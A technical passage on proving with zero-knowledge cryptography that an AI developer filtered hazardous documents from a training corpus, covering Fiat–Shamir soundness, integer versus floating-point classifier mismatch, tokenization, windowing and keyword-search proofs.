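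A single count of flagged documents reveals much less, at most 30 bits for a billion documents. Several counts can reveal more. If the developer publishes the number flagged among documents 1 to 1,000 and the number among documents 1 to 999, the difference is the result for document 1,000. A developer who joins proofs in a tree should therefore keep the counts at the lower nodes private.

A system of challenges leaks information too. Someone could post a thousand versions of a hazardous document online, wait for a crawler to collect them, and then ask the developer to prove why it removed each one. The answers would show which wordings passed, even if the proofs were perfectly zero-knowledge. The developer could limit the number of challenges or answer them only after it has stopped using that classifier.

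Failed proofs also leak information, though less obviously. Sable cannot prove a run if an intermediate value goes out of range, and whether this happens depends on the secret weights. Song shows that any failure rate above zero eventually lets an observer tell two models apart. Even at Song's target of about one failure in a million, a billion documents would produce around 950 failures. A filter's developer can find these documents with an ordinary run of the classifier and drop them before committing to the corpus, whereas a chatbot provider still has to answer the user when a proof fails.

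### The chance of a false proof among millions

The chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). So if each proof has soundness error ε, the chance that at least one false proof passes among n proofs is at most nε.

If ε is 2⁻¹⁰³, close to the figure Solberg gives for Sable, and the corpus has 61 million (about 2²⁶) leaf proofs, the total error is about 2⁻⁷⁷. With a billion separate proofs it would be about 2⁻⁷³. Both are still negligible, but a system designed for occasional use might have a smaller margin. For example, an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ is less than one in a trillion for a single proof, but about one in 1,100 for a billion.

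This calculation allows the developer only one attempt per proof. That is reasonable if a live verifier supplies the random numbers, because a failed attempt exposes the cheating. A published proof has no live verifier, so developers use the Fiat–Shamir transform, which hashes everything the prover has sent so far and uses the result as the next random number. Anyone can later recompute the hashes, but a cheating developer can retry in private, changing a harmless detail and hashing again until the number is favourable. It could do the same with a sample seeded by its own corpus commitment.

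The developer's chance of success therefore depends on the total number of hashes it can compute, Q. Solberg's theorem limits that chance to about Q × 2⁻¹⁰³·⁴. A developer that ran a million GPUs for a year, each computing ten billion hashes per second, would compute about 2⁷⁸ hashes and have at most roughly a one in 40 million chance of success. Spreading the same hashes over 61 million proofs wouldn't improve its chances.

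The exponent of 103.4 includes the work of solving a puzzle that slows down retries. Before learning which positions to open, the prover must find a number with a special hash, which takes about a billion tries. Without the puzzle, one attempt would have a 2⁻⁷³·⁴ chance of succeeding. With one attempt at each of 61 million proofs, the chance of success is about 2⁻⁴⁷·⁵, or one in 200 trillion, which is higher than 2⁻⁷⁷ but still very small.

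Song limits the chance that any proof accepted over the whole life of a service is false, instead of setting a separate limit for each proof. That chance stays below 2⁻⁴⁰ for up to 2⁶⁴ hashes, including those used in abandoned and retried proofs. A corpus audit needs this type of limit, but for a much stricter claim than Song's default settings prove.

### Why many rounds make retrying easier

Suppose a proof has ten rounds, and a cheating developer has a one-in-1,000 chance of passing each. With a live verifier, the developer would have to pass all ten on the first try, which has a probability of 10⁻³⁰. With Fiat–Shamir, the developer can retry the first round until it passes, keep that result, and move on to the second, which would take about 10,000 attempts in total for all ten rounds.

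*How hard are verifiable delay functions?* (2022) gives a general limit on this loss. If a cheat against the published version of a k-round proof succeeds with probability p after q hashes, a cheat against the live version succeeds with probability at least p/q^k. A Sable proof for one 4,096-token sequence draws about 510,000 random numbers, so this general result would give no useful security guarantee.

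Solberg instead shows round-by-round soundness, which means that each random number, taken alone, has at most a tiny chance of letting a false claim pass. A cheating developer therefore can't build up an advantage over many rounds, so retrying weakens the guarantee by only a factor of Q. One step of the argument combines existing theorems in a way that no published result covers exactly, but Solberg finds a wide margin at that step.

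### The 2025 attack on Fiat–Shamir

These limits treat the hash function as a random oracle, an idealised function whose outputs are completely random, but real hash functions are fixed programs. Cryptographers have long known of proofs that are secure with a random oracle and insecure with any real hash function. However, according to *How to prove false statements*, a16z crypto's summary of a talk by Rothblum, all the earlier examples were protocols designed to fail.

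In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) found an attack on proofs based on GKR, the layer-by-layer protocol behind many neural-network provers. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) summarises the result as showing that, for every hash function, there is a circuit built around that function for which the verifier accepts a false statement.

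The earlier matrix example helps explain how this can happen. The true product had rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), and its function had the value 100 at the random point (2, 3). A false product with rows (16, 22) and (43, 51) also gives 100 at that point. A developer normally can't exploit this, because the point comes from a hash of what the developer has already sent, so changing the claim would change the point. But if the circuit itself contains the hash function, it can calculate the point and adjust its real output to match a fixed false claim only at that point.

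Cryptographers disagree about how worrying this is. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Bruce Schneier calls the paper exciting in theory but expects no practical attacks, because the circuits are still "highly contrived". Matthew Green is more critical of the random oracle and similar idealised models. In *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025), he says they can create confidence in schemes that are completely insecure in practice, though he still describes the weaknesses as theoretical in *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)*.

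An ordinary hazard classifier doesn't compute hashes, so it looks very different from the circuits in the attack. The circuit for a whole-corpus proof is a little closer to them, because it hashes the documents to match them to the corpus commitment. In a recursive tree, it also runs the verifier's program, which contains the hash function used for Fiat–Shamir. An honest circuit uses these hashes only for checking. A dishonest developer who wrote the circuit might hide a trap in it, so auditors should write the circuit themselves or inspect it closely. They couldn't inspect secret weights this way, but nobody appears to have shown that weights alone can contain such a trap.

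Programming mistakes may be a more realistic danger. If the prover's software leaves part of the public statement out of the hash, the developer can change that part after seeing the random numbers. For a filter, the software must hash the corpus commitment, the classifier commitment and the threshold before it generates any random numbers. Sable also hashes its full statement first.

An auditor could avoid both the attack and the offline retries by supplying the random numbers live. The machine-checked results in *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates* apply to live proofs of this kind but do not cover the Fiat–Shamir version. If each of Sable's 510,000 random numbers needed its own 10-millisecond exchange, one proof would take an extra 85 minutes, though the developer could run many proofs at once. Such a proof would also convince only the auditor who took part, since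 anyone else would have to trust that the auditor hadn't shared the numbers in advance.

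## Whether the proved classifier is the filter that was used

A proof can be sound and reveal no secrets but still cover the wrong computation. A hazard filter is a chain of programs that search for keywords, split text into tokens, cut long documents into windows, run a neural network, and compare its score with a threshold. Most provers cover only an integer version of the network, while developers normally run classifiers in floating-point arithmetic.

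### Why the two versions can disagree

Floating-point arithmetic rounds after each step, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI, keeps eight binary digits of each number, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, because each result rounds back down, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258. GPUs usually keep running sums in a more precise format, which makes the rounding errors smaller but doesn't eliminate them. Solberg points out that a model's results therefore change with the GPU program, the shape of the batch and the order of the sums. A document's score could depend slightly on how many other documents were in its batch.

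Sumcheck in its usual form needs exact arithmetic, so Sable replaces the model with an integer function. It rounds the inputs of nearly all matrix products to whole numbers between −127 and 127, and it uses tables for steps such as the exponential in attention. Each input then has exactly one correct result, but the statement Sable proves does not involve the original BF16 model.

The integer version gives the same verdict as the original on most documents, because their scores are far from the threshold. But if the threshold is 0.0105 and a document scores 0.0104 in the original and 0.0106 in the integer version, the original keeps it and the integer version removes it. If the two versions disagree on 0.1% of documents, they disagree on a million documents out of a billion. Suppose the original kept half of these and the integer version would remove them. An honest developer who filtered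 with the original and proved the integer version would then have about a 90% chance of failing an audit of 4,603 random documents.

### How often verdicts might flip

Nobody seems to have published a flip rate for a hazard classifier. The nearest evidence comes from language models. Solberg counted how often rounded versions of three models picked the same next token as the BF16 originals, and compared Sable's integers with two common 8-bit formats.

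| Model | Sable's integer version | FP8 | INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.3% | 95.5% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 94.8% | 92.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.7% | 95.9% | 95.5% |

The integer version of a hazard classifier would probably agree with its original more often than the integer version of a language model does, because the classifier has only two verdicts, while a language model chooses among about 150,000 tokens, several of which are often almost equally likely. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 81.8% and the original scored 83.2%.

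Accuracy scores can hide flips, though, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 maths problems, the integer version of Qwen3-32B scored 1.7 points lower than the original. But the original solved 54 problems that the integer version missed, and the integer version solved 31 that the original missed, so the outcome changed for 6.4% of the full set.

The size of the rounding error is more useful for predicting flips. On MMLU questions, Solberg found that rounding changed the gap between the model's two leading answers by 1.8 to 2.3 nats, where one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A classifier with two outputs has a similar gap, the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) for a score of p. At the threshold of 0.0105, the log-odds are −4.55. A shift of 2 nats could move any document that originally scored between 0.0014 and 0.073 across the threshold. The error may be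 smaller in a hazard classifier, which has fewer layers.

The removal rates published by O'Brien and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the share of flipped verdicts. Their filter removed 4.96% of the annealing documents at a threshold of 0.0105 and 2.02% at 0.5, so 2.94% of the documents scored in between. The two thresholds are 4.55 nats apart in log-odds, so this range contains about 0.65% of documents per nat. If documents are equally dense on both sides of the lower threshold, the share of flipped verdicts is about 0.65% times the average shift in nats. An average shift of 0.15 nats would flip 0.1% of verdicts, and a shift of 2 nats would flip 1.3%. The annealing text has more science in it than ordinary web text, so the rate for a typical corpus could be lower.

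A direct measurement would take little computing. At the speed assumed earlier for plain runs, an H100 could score a million 1,000-token documents in about half an hour. The developer would do this once with each version.

### Making the integer classifier the official filter

The simplest remedy is to filter the corpus with the integer version, so that the proof and the filter use the same function and their verdicts cannot differ. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reject integer substitutes in proofs of training, where the aim is to show that particular GPU operations took place, but they consider the gap acceptable for inference.

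A developer who has already filtered with the original version can still use this remedy before training starts. For the clean-corpus statement, the developer runs the integer version on the retained documents and drops any that score too high. At a flip rate of 0.1%, this removes at most about a million documents in a billion. For the exact-filter statement, the developer has to filter the raw corpus again with the integer version.

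The developer must also measure the integer classifier's accuracy, because results for the original may not apply to it. O'Brien and colleagues had a labelled test set of 30,330 documents, of which 10,809 were target documents. If a classifier catches about 95% of target documents, the rate measured on a test set of that size has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points.

If the classifier is secret, the accuracy test is essential, because a classifier that gives every document a score of zero makes the clean-corpus statement true of any corpus. The auditor should choose labelled documents after the developer has committed to the classifier, and the developer should prove the classifier's verdicts on them. At the speed estimated for Sable, proving the verdicts on 30,330 documents of a thousand tokens each would take about 11 GPU-hours, though scientific papers are often several times longer.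 The test wouldn't expose a classifier that the developer had trained to give a low score to any document containing a secret phrase.

If rounding makes the classifier too inaccurate, the developer can use more precise numbers in the steps that matter most. In Qwen2.5-32B, raising the queries and keys (the numbers that attention uses to compare tokens) from 8 to 12 bits removed 37% of the integer version's loss in predicting text. Solberg estimates that this adds 30% to the proving time for 4,096 tokens and 68% for 16,384. The increase should be smaller for typical web documents, where attention is a smaller share of the work. The developer could also fine-tune the classifier with rounding switched on, so that it adapts to the less precise numbers.

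The developer also has to drop any document that sends an intermediate value out of range, because Sable can't prove that document's score. Solberg found no such case in 3,464 sequences of real text. If those sequences were typical of a corpus, the failure rate would be below about one in 1,150 with 95% confidence, which still allows up to about 870,000 failures in a billion documents.

### Proving the floating-point arithmetic itself

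The other remedy is to prove the arithmetic that the GPU performed. In the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the proof splits each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and significant digits, all whole numbers, and shows that the multiplication, addition and rounding follow the official standard. Each multiply-add takes about 90 constraints, which are equations that the proof must satisfy. The activation functions take only about 15 each, because a BF16 number has just 65,536 possible values and a table can list every result.

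ModernBERT-Large performs about one multiply-add per parameter for each token. Checking every multiply-add would take about 36 billion constraints per token, or 36 trillion for a thousand-token document. The design therefore checks 4,605 random entries of each matrix product. This takes about 66 billion constraints per document, counting four large products in each of the classifier's 28 layers and leaving out the comparisons between tokens in attention. That is about 500 times fewer than checking a thousand-token document in full, but random checks can miss small changes that would still alter a score.

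The developer must also be able to reproduce every intermediate number exactly, so it has to fix the GPU programs and batch shapes. The 1.6% to 8.2% slowdown measured for reproducible training comes mostly from the backward pass through attention. A filter has no backward pass, so its slowdown should be smaller. Numerical precision is a more serious problem. The circuit multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds the results in 32 bits, but O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier entirely in 32-bit arithmetic. If a developer also ran it that way, the proof would need a different circuit that multiplies 32-bit numbers.

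Approximate sumcheck might eventually make sampled entries unnecessary. Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues introduced it in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (2025). Ordinary sumcheck works because two different polynomials agree at only a few points. With real numbers, a false polynomial can be close to the true one over a wider range, so the difference at a random point might look like rounding error. As *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) explains, Bitan and colleagues extend sumcheck to real and complex numbers by using bounds on the size of that range. The 2026 paper applies approximate arithmetic to layered computations and analyzes the numerical error at each step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call approximate sumcheck a promising starting point but list the problem as open for floating-point arithmetic.

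An approximate proof would show only that a score is close to the claimed value, so the developer would need a margin below the threshold. If the error could be as large as 0.1 nats, the developer would have to remove every document scoring above 0.0095 instead of 0.0105. At the density estimated above, this would remove another 0.07% of documents.

The integer remedy is better for a new corpus, because existing protocols can cover every multiplication in an integer network. Proving floating-point arithmetic would mainly help a developer who has already trained a model on the filtered text and can no longer drop documents. Even that developer could instead use an integer proof of the small-fraction statement, with the limit set high enough to allow for the flipped verdicts.

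### Hashing the corpus

Whichever version of the network the developer proves, the proof must show that the input came from the committed text. This means proving the hashes that lead from each document to the corpus commitment. A trillion tokens at 4 bytes each make 4 TB of text, or 62.5 billion blocks of 64 bytes. Hashing them inside the proof would take about 49 GPU-hours at 2.8 microseconds per block, the highest of Solberg's figures, and 23 GPU-hours at the lowest. Joining the hashes into a tree adds a few billion blocks, less than a tenth of the total.

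At $2.50 per GPU-hour, this costs about $120, compared with roughly $940,000 for proving the classifier on all the text. Hashing also takes relatively little work in the floating-point design. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow about 7,500 constraints per block for the hash function SHA-256. At that rate, hashing the whole corpus would take as many constraints as fully checking the classifier's arithmetic on about 13 documents of a thousand tokens each.

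### From text to tokens

The corpus commitment covers text, but Sable's integer function takes a list of token numbers, so the developer has to prove that the tokens came from the text. Part of this is easy, because the proof can look up each token's characters in a table and check that they spell out the document.

However, the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. A tokenizer might represent "virus" as a single token, while a dishonest developer splits it into "vir" and "us", or into five letters. The classifier has rarely seen such splits in training and might give the document a lower score. The proof must therefore show that the developer used the standard split. Many tokenizers start with single characters and merge pairs in a fixed order of priority, so the proof would have to show that each merge followed that order. This takes more computation than checking that the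 tokens spell out the text, and it is unclear how much a whole corpus would require.

A developer can avoid the problem by using the same tokenizer for the classifier and the model it plans to train. It can then commit to the token numbers instead of the text. The developer could still split the text in an unusual way, but the model would have to train on the same split, so the classifier would at least score exactly the tokens used in training.

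### Cutting long documents into windows

A classifier can read only a limited number of tokens at a time. Some developers truncate longer documents, so the classifier never scores the text beyond the cut. A developer could place 8,192 harmless tokens in front of a laboratory protocol and still pass verification with an honest proof of the truncated run. O'Brien and colleagues avoid this by scoring every chunk of a document.

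To prove this, the developer must show that the windows cover the whole document without gaps, using the same kind of range check that prevents missing leaves in a proof tree. The rule for where to cut also has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise the developer could cut through the middle of a dangerous passage so that neither half scores above the threshold. A fixed rule will still sometimes split a dangerous passage by chance. Overlapping the windows reduces this risk. For very long documents, an overlap of 1,024 tokens between 8,192-token windows adds about 14% to the computation.

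A developer might choose shorter windows to suit the prover. FlashProve, for example, handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, so an average document from O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining text would need two windows. The classifier might score short passages differently, and each additional window adds another chance of a false alarm, so the developer would need to repeat the accuracy test with the shorter windows.

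### The threshold and the rule for removal

The threshold has to be part of the public statement. In the pipeline of O'Brien and colleagues, changing it from 0.0105 to 0.5 changes the verdicts on about 2.6 million annealing documents. The threshold also means little without the classifier's measured accuracy at that threshold, particularly if the classifier is secret.

Proving the comparison itself takes almost no work. Sable expresses a model's final outputs in units of 1/256 nat, so the developer can prove that a score is below 0.0105 by showing that the hazardous output is at least 1,164 units lower than the harmless one, without computing the score as a probability.

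The statement also has to describe what happened after removal. In one version of their pipeline, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed annealing documents with others flagged by the keyword list but not by the classifier, to keep a similar amount of science in the text. The clean-corpus statement would still be true, because the replacements had passed the filter. But the exact-filter statement would be false unless it included the replacement rule, because the final text also contained documents added after the removal.

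### Proving a keyword search

For a two-stage filter, the developer has to prove that each retained document either has too few terms from the keyword list or scores below the classifier's threshold in every window. In O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline, the keyword list alone decides 91.58% of the pretraining documents, so a proof about the classifier does not cover most of the corpus.

Cryptographers can prove that a hidden text does or doesn't match a pattern by proving the run of a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads one character at a time. Suppose the list has the single term "aav". The machine's state is the number of letters of that term that the text so far ends with, and this table gives the next state:

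| Current state | Next character is "a" | Next character is "v" | Any other character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 (match) | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For the text "raav2", the states are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, with a match at the fourth character. The developer commits to the states and uses a lookup argument to show that every step appears in the table. To hide the match, the developer would have to claim that the "v" took the machine from state 2 to state 0, but the table has no such row.

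One machine can search for all 6,178 terms at once. Its state records the longest prefix of any term that matches the end of the text read so far. The 100 sample terms that O'Brien and colleagues published average about 18 characters, so the full list needs at most about 111,000 states. With 256 possible values for the next byte, the table has about 28 million rows, less than half the size of the one Sable already uses.

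The machine also has to count matches, which requires an exact rule. O'Brien and colleagues describe their rule in one place as escalating documents with two or more terms, and in another as passing those with no more than two. A document with exactly two terms would go to the classifier under the first wording but not under the second. The statement must also specify whether a repeated term counts twice, whether a term can match inside a longer word, and how to treat capital letters. If only different terms count, the machine can store the first one it finds and escalate the document when a different one appears.

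We can estimate the GPU time needed to prove a keyword search from Solberg's hashing measurements. Proving the hash of a 64-byte block takes 5,344 committed values, or about 84 per byte. A keyword search might need about five per byte for the character, the state and the count. At the same speed per value, proving the search over 4 TB of text would take about 3 GPU-hours. The larger lookup table could make this slower, and a secret keyword list would also need a proof that the table matches it. But even at ten times the estimate, proving the search would take less than 0.1% of the 52,000 to 67,000 GPU-hours needed to prove the classifier on the escalated text.

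If this estimate is about right, the keyword list removes most of the proving work, because it exempts about 82% of the tokens from the classifier and adds almost no computation. The developer could also prove the keyword result for the whole corpus, which would make it practical to sample mainly from flagged documents. Flagged documents are longer than average, but proving the scores of the 404,000 needed to catch one of a thousand violations among a billion documents would still take only about 350 GPU-hours, compared with 1,700 for a sample from the whole corpus.
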